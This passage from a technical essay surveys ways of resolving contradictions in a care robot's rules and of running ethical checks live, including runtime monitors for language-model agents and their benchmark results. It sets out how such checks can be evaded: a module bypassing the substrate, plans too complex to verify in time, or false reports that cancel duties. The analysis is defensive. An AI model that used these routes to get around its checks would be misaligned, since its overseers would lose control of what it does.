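The minimal repairs are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal cores, and the minimal cores are also the minimal hitting sets of the minimal repairs. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) states both directions, crediting Reiter (1987) and Liffiton and Sakallah (2008). In the example, the minimal sets that hit both repairs, {1} and {2, 3}, are the original cores, {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

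Listing every core can be impractical. If a second module supplied its own copy of each of the care robot's eight premises, there would be 2⁸ = 256 minimal cores, one for each choice of copies, but only eight minimal repairs, each deleting both copies of one premise. A solver can find a smallest repair without listing the cores. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) points out that when a MaxSAT solver satisfies as many premises as possible, the premises left unsatisfied form a smallest repair.

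It is reasonable to suspect a premise that appears in every core, but such a premise is not always faulty. The faulty SUMO axiom in the previous section appeared in all 67 cores, and deleting it removed them all. The duty to stay with Smith also appears in every core here, but nothing is wrong with it.

### Refusing the module or rechecking the facts

If the contradiction appears during installation, the simplest policy is to refuse the new module. The hospital then gives up whatever the module offered. Which module gets rejected also depends on the order of installation. If the hospital had installed COLT before GEN, it would reject GEN, and the robot would never learn that Smith is poor. Refusing modules also doesn't help when the conflict arises from a fact the robot learns on the ward.

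The alternative is to repair the modules. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that the corrected premises must then go back into the modules' own representations and code, reversing the process that produced their logical descriptions, but they don't explain how. If COLT runs on a neural network, deleting its duty from the declared list won't change the network's recommendations. The pool will then pass the check because the list is false. Until someone has changed and retested the network, refusing the module is safer.

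If a belief in the core is doubtful, the robot can recheck it. The care robot's core contains only two reports worth checking: that Smith needs money and that no legal work is available. *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (2019) sketches a procedure for an agent whose information supports several incompatible descriptions of the world. The agent keeps each maximal consistent set and searches, level by level, for information that would resolve the conflict.

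Rechecking takes time, and it achieves nothing if the reports are true. It can also introduce bias if the robot rechecks only inconvenient beliefs and stops at the first convenient answer. Suppose Smith is poor and each check has an independent 10% chance of wrongly reporting that he isn't. After three checks, the chance of at least one wrong report is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The hospital should decide in advance how many checks to make and how to combine them.

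### Ranking premises

A robot that can't wait for a person needs some order in which to give things up. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, propose one for agents with beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. These take the form of ranked rules that can have exceptions. The agent works out what to aim for as follows:

1. Start with observations, which nothing can override.
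2. Find the rules whose conditions hold and whose conclusions don't contradict anything accepted so far.
3. Apply the highest-ranked of these rules and add the logical consequences.
4. Repeat until no rule applies.

We can treat the care robot's six facts as observations and its duty and prohibition as obligations. If the prohibition ranks higher, the robot accepts ¬illegal-act, which implies ¬take-care and blocks COLT's duty. If COLT's duty ranks higher, the robot accepts take-care, which implies illegal-act and blocks the prohibition. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) also allows equal ranks, in which case the procedure returns both outcomes and something else has to choose between them.

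Four components can be ranked in 24 ways, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six rankings that put beliefs first. They argue that when a belief conflicts with an obligation, the agent has violated the obligation, and that giving the obligation priority would be wishful thinking. The first row of the table of deletions is an example of such thinking. Smith's poverty makes the robot's duties impossible to fulfil, so the robot concludes that he isn't poor.

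A ranking gives an answer quickly, but *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) notes that BOID's order is fixed in advance, so a duty that is usually minor stays minor even when it matters most. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) instead has the agent obey as many important norms as it can while keeping violations as minor as possible. It reports that the agent behaved reasonably in four vacuum-cleaning scenarios. To use this method in a hospital, somebody would have to assign a number to how bad it would be to neglect Smith.

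Broersen and colleagues also show why looking only at a minimal core can lead to the wrong choice. In an example they take from earlier work, Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and he must tell Bob if he won't do Bob's task. Suppose the penalty is 1 for breaking the promise to Bob, 2 for breaking the promise to Chris, and 5 for failing to warn Bob. If Al can't reach Bob, letting Bob down carries a total penalty of 6, so he should let Chris down. The core contains only the two promises, so judging by it alone would favor letting Bob down. BOID therefore works out complete outcomes before choosing one.

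### Revising beliefs

The best-known theory of how to give up beliefs is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Its main principles are that the agent accepts the new information, ends up with consistent beliefs unless the new information contradicts itself, and gives up no more than it has to. If the new information is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent adds it and gives up nothing.

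If new information contradicts the agent's beliefs, the agent finds the largest sets of old beliefs that are compatible with it, selects the best of these sets, keeps what they have in common and adds the new information. Suppose the care robot holds the other seven premises when GEN reports that Smith needs money. There are seven largest compatible sets, each missing a different premise. If the robot has no reason to prefer any of them, it must keep only what all seven have in common. They have nothing in common, so this most cautious revision discards every premise except GEN's report.

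To avoid this, the robot needs a ranking of its beliefs, which the AGM principles don't supply. They also give priority to the newest report, even if it comes from the worst sensor. And if the list of beliefs includes duties written as plain sentences, the method can discard "do nothing illegal" as readily as an outdated address. AGM suits the robot's beliefs, provided the duties stay on a separate list.

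### Letting some rules yield to others

Sometimes people can rewrite a rule instead of deleting it. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, repair the conflict described earlier between the rules for a smoke alarm and for a person on the floor who refuses help. In their version, the robot must call the emergency services within two minutes of the alarm, but a refusal blocks calls for four minutes (their text gives three). Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict, because the robot can wait until the ban ends and still call in time.

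The drawback of shortening the ban is that after one minute, no rule stops the robot from calling against the person's wishes, even if there is no fire. Later in the article, Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority over the ban, which would resolve the conflict without shortening the ban for everyone else.

They also found that the original rule prevented the robot from calling on behalf of an unconscious person, who can't consent. The revised ban applies only if the person responds, so the robot now needs a way to detect responses, which may require new hardware or software.

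For the care robot, an engineer could write "take care of the patient's needs unless every way of doing so is illegal". This defeasible rule makes the pool consistent, so the prover no longer reports a problem, even though Smith still has no money. A separate log of every use of the exception would keep the problem visible.

*Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions* (2022) mentions the legal principle that a more specific law overrides a more general one. That principle doesn't help here, because neither "take care of the patient" nor "do nothing illegal" is a special case of the other.

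### Living with the contradiction

Cyc, a vast knowledge base of common sense, keeps incompatible statements in separate contexts called microtheories. Cycorp's *Microtheory* defines one as a group of assertions that share a set of assumptions. According to *Microtheories v2*, Cyc requires consistency only within each context, because nobody could expect a common-sense knowledge base with millions of facts to be consistent as a whole. Cycorp's *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998) says that Cyc has a theory of how to import assertions from one context into another. In an online discussion, Doug Foxvog, a former Cycorp ontologist, explains that users choose which contexts their project draws on and can make subcontexts inaccessible to each other.

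Contexts would be useful for the television drama that gave COLT its plan, because they would keep what is true in the drama separate from the robot's beliefs about the hospital. But putting COLT's duty in one context and the prohibition in another would only recreate the local check, in which every module passes. The robot acts in a single world, so it must combine the relevant contexts before acting, and then the contradiction returns. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *CYC* (1997), called the project's treatment of inconsistent beliefs and several other problems "disappointingly weak".

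Paraconsistent logics avoid explosion in different ways. In Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, a statement can be both true and false. If "Smith needs money" is both, then "Smith needs money or the robot must sell drugs" is true even if the robot needn't sell drugs, so the second step of explosion fails.

Unfortunately, that step is an instance of resolution, the rule used in all seven steps of the care-robot proof, so the logic blocks those steps too. In this logic, the robot's eight premises even have a model, in which every statement is both true and false. The logic would therefore never reveal a conflict, and an engineer should use it only after a classical prover has checked for conflicts.

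Another option is to accept only what follows from every maximal consistent part of the pool. For the care robot, each part omits one of the eight premises. "The robot sells drugs" follows from some parts but not others, so the robot leaves it undecided. If the pool also contains the battery level, every part includes it, and the robot can still decide when to recharge. This lets the robot continue unrelated work but doesn't resolve the conflict about Smith.

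### Conflicting reports from several agents

In a group of robots and sensors, contradictory reports are almost certain. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, add an adjudicator that decides what to believe. It divides an ethical principle into clauses and records whether each agent believes a clause, believes its negation or withholds judgement. Its own belief then has one of four levels:

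- Level 1: at least one other agent believes the statement.
- Level 2: believing it is also more reasonable than withholding judgement.
- Level 3: believing it is also more reasonable than believing its negation.
- Level 4: every agent believes it.

Other things being equal, "more reasonable" means that more agents take that view.

In the worked case, a NATO squad must decide whether to destroy a former hospital that may contain terrorists, civilians or nobody. Of the five clauses in the doctrine of double effect, the only one in dispute is whether the attack would do enough good on balance. The table shows how strongly the adjudicator believes that the attack would not do enough good, and how long ShadowProver took to reason about each report.

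| Report | Agent's view of the clause | Adjudicator's level | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone: nobody is inside | Fails | 3 | 3.52 |
| Faulty low-altitude drone: somebody is both inside and not inside | Withholds | 2 | 3.82 |
| Radar: two people are assembling a weapon | Holds | 1 | 2.88 |
| Repaired low-altitude drone: they are civilians with a car engine | Fails | 3 | 2.87 |

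The adjudicator ends at level 3 and doesn't approve the attack. Bringsjord and colleagues say they implemented only part of the reasoning in ShadowProver, so the times don't measure a complete decision.

The second row doesn't fit the definitions. At that point no agent believes the clause holds, so a belief that reaches level 2 should automatically reach level 3. All four published results fit if the definitions of levels 2 and 3 are swapped.

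The final verdict also has a weaker basis than it seems. The two drones agree that the attack would not do enough good, but their reasons conflict, since one reports an empty building and the other reports civilians inside. Bringsjord and colleagues describe their method as weighing the agents' arguments, but the levels in this case depend only on how many agents hold each view. An adjudicator that compared the reasons would find that the high-altitude drone had missed two people, and would discount its report.

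Treating the faulty drone as undecided is sensible, but the simple logic used for the case doesn't justify it. Under one of the logic's rules, an agent believes whatever its other beliefs prove. A drone with contradictory beliefs therefore believes both the clause and its negation, whereas an undecided drone would believe neither.

Adjudication could help the care robot settle whether Smith is poor when a nurse contradicts the billing system, but it can't settle whether the law matters more than his needs.

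### May a machine drop a duty?

A robot should give up a belief only in response to evidence about whether it is true, never merely because the belief makes a duty impossible to fulfil. If the evidence supports the belief, the robot may have to suspend the duty, but it should record the failure so that the duty can still guide later repairs and apologies.

Under this rule, whoever controls the robot's beliefs can also release it from its duties. A faulty or hostile module could falsely report that the robot's arm is broken, and the robot would stop lifting patients. A report that cancels a duty should therefore require stronger evidence than one that doesn't, ideally from a second source.

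When two duties conflict and the facts are right, people have to decide which duty takes priority. Voting on each premise may not settle the matter. Suppose an ethicist rejects the rule that care means giving money, a lawyer rejects the duty to take care of every need, and COLT's maker rejects the ban on illegal acts. Each accepts the other seven premises, which are consistent. But every premise gets at least two of the three votes, so the majority keeps all eight and the contradiction remains.

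*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that can make the discussion easier. It uses a language model to explain each conflict and suggest two repairs for people to choose from. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each repaired one set of rules with the tool and another without it. Each group resolved all four problems within the 25-minute limit with the tool, compared with two without it. But the study measured only whether the conflicts disappeared, so deleting the care robot's ban on illegal acts would also count as a success.

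Calinescu and colleagues say that agreeing on which values take priority is an open problem. They recommend cancelling the robot if the people concerned can't agree on the requirements, and consider this a good outcome. A hospital that has already deployed its robot can't take its time deciding, so it also needs a safe way for the robot to behave in the meantime.

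## Running the check on a live agent

An engineer checking the care robot's rules at a desk can let the prover run all night, but on the ward the check has to finish after a module proposes an action and before the motors carry it out. The result is useful only while the facts it is based on are still true.

### Where the check sits

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want an ethical substrate beneath a robot's higher-level software. This substrate would have to approve every action the robot plans, including those that later modules propose, even if the higher-level software has its own ethical controls.

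They put the check in the operating system because people can easily remove software that sits above it. They compare ethical controls at that higher level to the speed limiters in cars, many of which people can disable by following instructions online, without making the car drive any worse. In one of their stories, terrorists steal a military robot and remove its excellent high-level ethical controls.

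The proposal shares a weakness with the speed limiters that manufacturers build into cars, which owners disable. A thief could likewise replace a robot's whole operating system. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that stripping out the controls would be "simply not possible" in the future they hope for, but they don't say what would prevent it. One option is motor controllers that accept only commands digitally signed by the substrate. A thief who removed the substrate would then have to replace the motor controllers too before the robot could move.

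Wherever the check is placed, it controls the robot's behaviour only if every action passes through it. If COLT can send commands straight to the robot's arm, the robot could sell drugs even after the check has proved that it must not. Commands to the network connection and loudspeaker must also pass through the check, because the robot could use them to order chemicals or ask a visitor to sell the drugs.

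The check also needs a useful description of each action. The substrate could check motor commands such as "close the gripper", but nobody could write rules that link all of these to selling drugs. It could instead check higher-level plans such as "take package 12 to the car park", but then it has to assume that the motors will carry out the plan and do nothing else. A robot approved to walk to the car park could hand the package to a buyer when it arrives. So the substrate needs a prover to check the plans and a simpler program to compare the robot's movements with the approved plan.

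### A time budget

Suppose the care robot chooses its next action twice a second, so each cycle lasts 500 milliseconds. If it spends 80 milliseconds reading its sensors and updating its facts, and 20 sending commands to the motors, the check can take at most 400 milliseconds.

The engineer has to compare this limit with the slowest checks, because the average is a poor measure of safety. The robot makes 86,400 checks in a 12-hour shift. If 99.9% of them finish in time, about 86 are late.

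The facts also age while the prover works. If the robot reads its sensors at the start of the cycle, begins to move 500 milliseconds later and takes two seconds to complete the movement, the facts have to stay true for 2.5 seconds. A slower proof makes this worse:

- At 22:00:00, Smith's chart shows that he has had no morphine tonight. The robot proposes to give him a dose, and the prover starts work.
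- At 22:00:02, a nurse gives Smith his morphine and updates the chart.
- At 22:00:03, the prover approves the robot's dose.

The proof is valid, but one of its premises is now false. To avoid a second dose, the robot can look up the premises again just before it acts, which is much faster than repeating the proof. This works if the prover has derived that the action is permissible, since the proof lists the facts it used. If the approval only means that the prover found no contradiction, the robot has no such list, and any new fact could matter.

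### When no answer arrives

Some checks will time out however good the prover is, so the engineer has to decide in advance what the robot does then.

| After a timeout, the robot | Reasonable example | Example where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the action | Handing over a controlled drug | Smith is choking, and the action would clear his airway |
| Switches to a safe default | Stopping while it drives along a corridor | Stopping while it holds Smith above his bed |
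| Proceeds | Catching a patient who falls | Carrying out a drug sale hidden in a very complicated plan |

Waiting can itself break a duty, so blocking the action and calling a human, as Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello proposed in 2006, is not always the cautious choice. If a robot must call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm, and placing the call takes 15 seconds, the prover has at most 105 seconds to finish. The time limit for a check should therefore depend on the deadlines of the robot's duties as well as on its control cycle.

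The robot should start a step only if it already has an approved way to end it, because a single default such as "stop moving" won't suit every situation. Before it lifts Smith, for example, it gets approval both to lift him and to lower him back onto the bed. If the next check times out, it lowers him. This can still fail if somebody has moved the bed.

Proceeding after a timeout is dangerous because a module could avoid the check by submitting plans too complicated for the prover to check in time. Blocking plans that time out would let a faulty module stop the robot from acting by submitting the same plans. Giving each module its own share of the prover's time would at least prevent COLT's plans from delaying those of other modules.

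For emergencies, the engineer can approve a few actions in advance, such as braking or calling a nurse, and let the robot take them without a live check. The list should be short, because the robot may take these actions in circumstances that nobody considered.

### How fast are the checks?

In 2021, ShadowProver spent three to four seconds on each report about the former hospital, which is as long as six to eight of the care robot's cycles. A newer computer would be faster, but these were small problems with only a few agents. Users can also add their own inference rules, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain in their work on double effect, and each new rule gives the program more to try. ShadowProver seems better suited to checking a plan before the robot sets out than to approving each movement.

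Qu and Veres (2018), in *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning*, restrict the robot's rules to propositional logic to make checks much faster. In their system, each statement is true, false or unknown. Each rule sets a statement to true or false when some condition holds. All rules whose conditions hold take effect at once, and the process repeats. Two rules conflict if they take effect together and set the same statement to opposite values. The program looks for conflicts as follows:

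1. For each statement, collect the conditions under which some rule sets it to true and the conditions under which some rule sets it to false.
2. Find the situations in which at least one condition of each kind holds.
3. Starting from every possible input, work out which situations the rules can lead to, one step at a time.
4. If one of these situations is also in the set from step 2, stop and report the conflict.

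The program can also return a shortest sequence of steps that leads to the conflict, which helps the engineer or the robot find the cause.

There can be far too many situations to list, so the program stores them in binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches merge. A diagram can describe an enormous set compactly if the set has a regular structure, but some sets need enormous diagrams.

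#### A glass or a patch of light

In one case study, a household robot sees something roll across a table. It may be a glass, which will break if it falls, or only a moving patch of light. If the robot has evidence for both, neither of its options satisfies its rules. Doing nothing would let a glass fall and break, and reaching for a patch of light would count as a sensing error. The robot then collects more sensor data to find out which it is.

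This is a good use of a contradiction, but the glass keeps rolling while the robot looks again. The rules also treat reaching for a patch of light as no more acceptable than breaking a glass, whereas a person would simply put out a hand.

Qu and Veres also check whether the rules eventually lead to a settled decision, a property they call stability. Suppose we add two rules: stop the object if it will end up useless, and don't stop it if it won't. If the robot plans to stop the glass, the glass will survive, so the robot plans not to stop it. But then the glass will break, so the robot plans to stop it again. The robot never reaches a decision, although no two rules conflict at any single step.

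#### Would it catch the care robot?

The care robot's rules need one change because a rule in this system cannot conclude "the robot sells drugs *or* does other legal work". We instead write that if the robot has money and no other legal activity, it sells drugs. Suppose take-care and needs-money start as true, and other-legal-activity and illegal-act start as false. In four steps, the rules set give-money, have-money, sell-drug and finally illegal-act to true.

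The last step overturns a value that the robot started with. Qu and Veres first define this as an inconsistency, then relax the definition because the starting value may come from a faulty sensor and the rules may be correcting it. Their fast program uses the relaxed definition, so it would let the care robot pass even though illegal-act is now true. Similarly, in one of their own examples, a statement *a* starts as true and the rules make it false, and they call the system consistent.

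Correcting a starting value makes sense for a belief about a glass but not for a prohibition. The engineer can fix this by adding a rule that sets illegal-act to false under all conditions. That rule conflicts with the drug law as soon as sell-drug is true, and the program reports the conflict.

#### Measured times

To test the speed, Qu and Veres used artificial rules in which each statement determines the next one. They compared their program with general-purpose formulas in the same model checker, a tool that searches all the situations a system can reach. Times are in seconds:

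| Statements | Reachable situations | Consistency, general formula | Consistency, fast program | Stability, general formula | Stability, fast program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.049 | < 0.001 | 1.884 | 0.001 |
| 160 | 4.3 × 10⁴⁰ | 0.310 | < 0.001 | 10.381 | 0.002 |
| 256 | 3.4 × 10⁶⁹ | 1.154 | < 0.001 | 38.216 | 0.010 |
| 288 | 1.5 × 10⁷⁹ | 0.571 | < 0.001 | 19.169 | 0.066 |
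| 352 | 2.7 × 10⁹⁸ | 2.242 | < 0.001 | 73.112 | 0.022 |

Even the slowest result for the fast program would fit easily into a cycle of 500 milliseconds. But the text describes the consistency figure as the time for building the diagrams, so the search for reachable situations may not be included. The artificial rules are also very regular, which suits binary decision diagrams, and a hospital's rules would be much less regular. The general formulas took half as long for 288 statements as for 256, so an engineer can't safely estimate the time for a larger rulebook from a smaller one.

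### Doing the work in advance

A live check takes the least computation when the prover has run beforehand. If an engineer tests every combination of GEN's two facts when the hospital installs COLT, as described earlier, the robot can store the results and look up the right one on the ward.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional open fact. Twenty facts give about a million combinations, which a computer can easily store, but forty give about a trillion. The stored answers also become invalid when somebody changes a rule or installs a module, because a new module may introduce a conflict in a previously harmless combination.

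For changes that nobody anticipated, the robot can often reuse its last result. After a successful check it keeps the model, and after a failed one it keeps the inconsistent core:

| Change to the pool | If the pool was consistent | If the pool was contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a sentence | It stays consistent if the saved model satisfies the new sentence. Otherwise, search again. | It stays contradictory. |
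| Someone removes a sentence | It stays consistent. | It stays contradictory unless the sentence was in the saved core. If it was, search again. |

A changed fact counts as one removal and one addition. Suppose the saved model makes needs-money false, and GEN now reports that Smith needs money. The model doesn't satisfy the report, so the prover has to search again. If GEN reports that Smith has moved to bed 6, and this fact is already true in the model or can be added without breaking a rule, the pool is still consistent. Evaluating a sentence in a small model takes far less time than a proof search, so the robot can also check facts this way when they arrive while the prover is working.

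### Fast layers and slow layers

A robot can also reserve its slow logic for difficult cases. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a stack of four layers that their laboratory was adding to DIARC, a control system for robots:

1. Very fast, shallow reasoning, inspired by the software framework behind IBM's quiz-playing system Watson.
2. Reasoning by analogy with earlier ethical decisions.
3. Proofs in DCEC.
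4. DCEC with conditional logic, which can express statements such as "if the nurse had come sooner, the patient would have lived".

A layer that can't settle a case passes it to the next layer. Suppose the fast layer takes one millisecond, a proof in DCEC takes three seconds, and one action in 200 needs a proof. The average delay is then 16 milliseconds, but the robot still waits three seconds in the difficult cases, where a late answer may do the most harm.

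The bigger risk is that the fast layer approves an action it should have sent to the slower layers. Suppose it wrongly approves a fraction *m* of forbidden actions, and the slower layers wrongly approve a fraction *s* of the rest. The whole stack then approves a fraction *m* + (1 − *m*)*s* of forbidden actions. If *m* is 5%, one forbidden action in twenty is approved even if the slower layers make no mistakes.

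A shallow layer could easily miss the care robot's conflict, because "take care of the patient" and "the patient needs money" look harmless, and drugs come up only after several more steps of reasoning. If the hospital once allowed a robot to sell a patient's old furniture to pay his rent, the analogy layer might wrongly treat selling his spare morphine as a similar case.

A safer design lets the fast layer approve only actions that a prover has already shown to be permissible in the relevant circumstances. The fast layer sends everything else to the slower layers. Its mistakes then cause delays, but they don't let a forbidden action through.

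Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the stack doesn't meet their own requirement. DIARC calls it only when the stack classifies a situation as ethically charged, so some plans and changes to modules never reach it.

### Checks for language-model agents

Much recent work on live checks concerns language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. A call such as "cancel reservation RES123" is easier to check than a motor command because it names the action and the thing it affects. These agents often take a second or more to choose a call, so users may not notice a short check.

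#### Verifying a plan before using it

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's whole plan before the agent calls any tools. A language model writes the plan as a chart of steps and conditions, and the program verifier Dafny tries to prove that every route through the chart follows the rules.

For example, an airline's policy forbids cancelling a reservation after the passenger has flown part of it. The corresponding formula requires an earlier call to have checked the same reservation and found no completed flights. If a plan looks up the reservation, checks when the customer booked it and then cancels it, Dafny rejects the plan because it never checks for completed flights. The language model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times.

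Dafny has ten seconds to check each step of the plan. If the plan still hasn't passed after all the retries, the agent uses the version that satisfied the most checks. That version may still break a rule, so a monitor checks each call during execution. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls, tests the rules on that record and blocks the call if it breaks one. The monitor doesn't need a theorem prover because it examines one actual history instead of every possible one.

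He and colleagues tested four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 from Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks with files and other software. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. Each cell gives the best result without SOTERIA, then the result with it.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
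| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

With SOTERIA, the agents broke no rules in any of the tests. The same formulas controlled the agents and scored them, which makes this result less surprising. While auditing the results, He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones. The result shows that the monitor enforces its formulas, but an agent could still break a rule that had no formula, and its score would not change.

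The monitor also prevented most of the violations. On the airline tasks, agents with an unverified plan committed 13 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 27 with Gemini. Verifying the plans reduced these to 10 and 24, and adding ready-made plans for common procedures changed them to 12 and 22. Verifying a plan doesn't help much if the agent then departs from it, and only the monitor brought both counts to zero.

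The plan mainly helps the agent finish the task after the monitor blocks a call. It can also include duties that a monitor can't enforce by blocking, such as reading a file back after writing it. But the size of the benefit is uncertain. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a monitor without a verified plan, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

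For the airline tasks, the median planning time per conversation turn was between 0.42 and 2.67 seconds, depending on the model. One turn in a hundred took longer than about five to eight seconds. These times are acceptable for a customer-service chat. In principle, though, an eight-step plan could reach Dafny's time limit on every step, so a single attempt would take 80 seconds.

#### Compiling the rules into a game

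*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does more of the reasoning before the agent starts. In its main example, an agent books business trips. The agent must check the distance before booking, may not book a flight for a trip of less than 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

MENTOR turns the rules about the order of events into a game between the agent and its environment. The agent chooses a tool, the environment determines the result, and the agent wins if it completes its task without breaking a rule. A program works out in advance which tools are unsafe in each position and which would bring the agent closer to finishing. During the task, MENTOR only tracks the moves and looks up the current position. The SMT solver Z3 handles rules about the details of a tool call, such as the seat class, and can suggest a permitted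 alternative.

The table shows the percentage of tasks on which all five runs succeeded, without and with MENTOR:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 → 77 | 64 → 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 → 63 | 58 → 72 |
| Shop | 21 → 40 | 23 → 26 |
| Airline | 34 → 61 | 55 → 64 |

The improvement is substantial in most rows, but even the best result leaves 23% of tasks on which at least one run failed.

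One task from the Sneaky Sasquatch set shows how blocking can leave a duty unfulfilled. An agent has to treat a patient with low magnesium and must check the food inventory before giving him anything. A small model, Llama 3.1, tried to give him milk without checking. MENTOR blocked the call and returned an instruction to check the inventory, but the model repeated the blocked call and the patient got nothing. Another version of MENTOR changes the model's next-word probabilities so that it can't write the name of an unsafe tool. With that version, the model checked the inventory and gave the patient cheese.

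Anand and colleagues call the added delay negligible, which is true for some of the models they tested. On the operations tasks, Llama 3.1's time per call rose from 0.59 to 0.73 seconds with written feedback, but to 2.26 seconds when MENTOR controlled the model's choice of words. On the shop tasks, controlling word choice also more than doubled the number of calls. Multiplying the average time per call by the average number of calls gives roughly 50 seconds per task instead of 5.

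MENTOR also depends on a language model to translate the request and the tools' written replies into facts. With GPT-4.1 as the translator, an agent using Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks. With several smaller models that had no special training, that share fell to between 2% and 7%, although the rules were the same. The choice of translating model made little difference on the shop tasks.

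#### A narrower question

Both systems compare an agent's behaviour with rules somebody has already accepted, while the pooled check tests whether those rules and the facts can all be true together. If the care robot used SOTERIA with a duty to give Smith money and a ban on selling drugs, the planner could keep proposing plans and Dafny could keep rejecting them. The monitor would block the drug sale, but neither program would report that no acceptable plan exists.

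MENTOR comes closer to the general check because its game tests whether the agent can still finish without breaking a rule. But the game covers only rules about tools and their results. It wouldn't include the robot's lack of legal work unless somebody wrote that into the rules. It also doesn't cover what the agent tells people, so a robot that persuaded a visitor to sell the drugs would pass.

Checking the details of a call separately can also hide a conflict. Suppose a traveller has no urgent reason for the trip, the trains are full, and the only seats left on the plane are in business class. In the game, booking a flight counts as progress, but Z3 rejects the only booking that could succeed. MENTOR also stops the agent from ending the task, because nobody has booked the trip. In the tests on MANTRA's tasks, MENTOR kept up this block for 25 tool calls and then let the agent stop with the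 duty unfulfilled.
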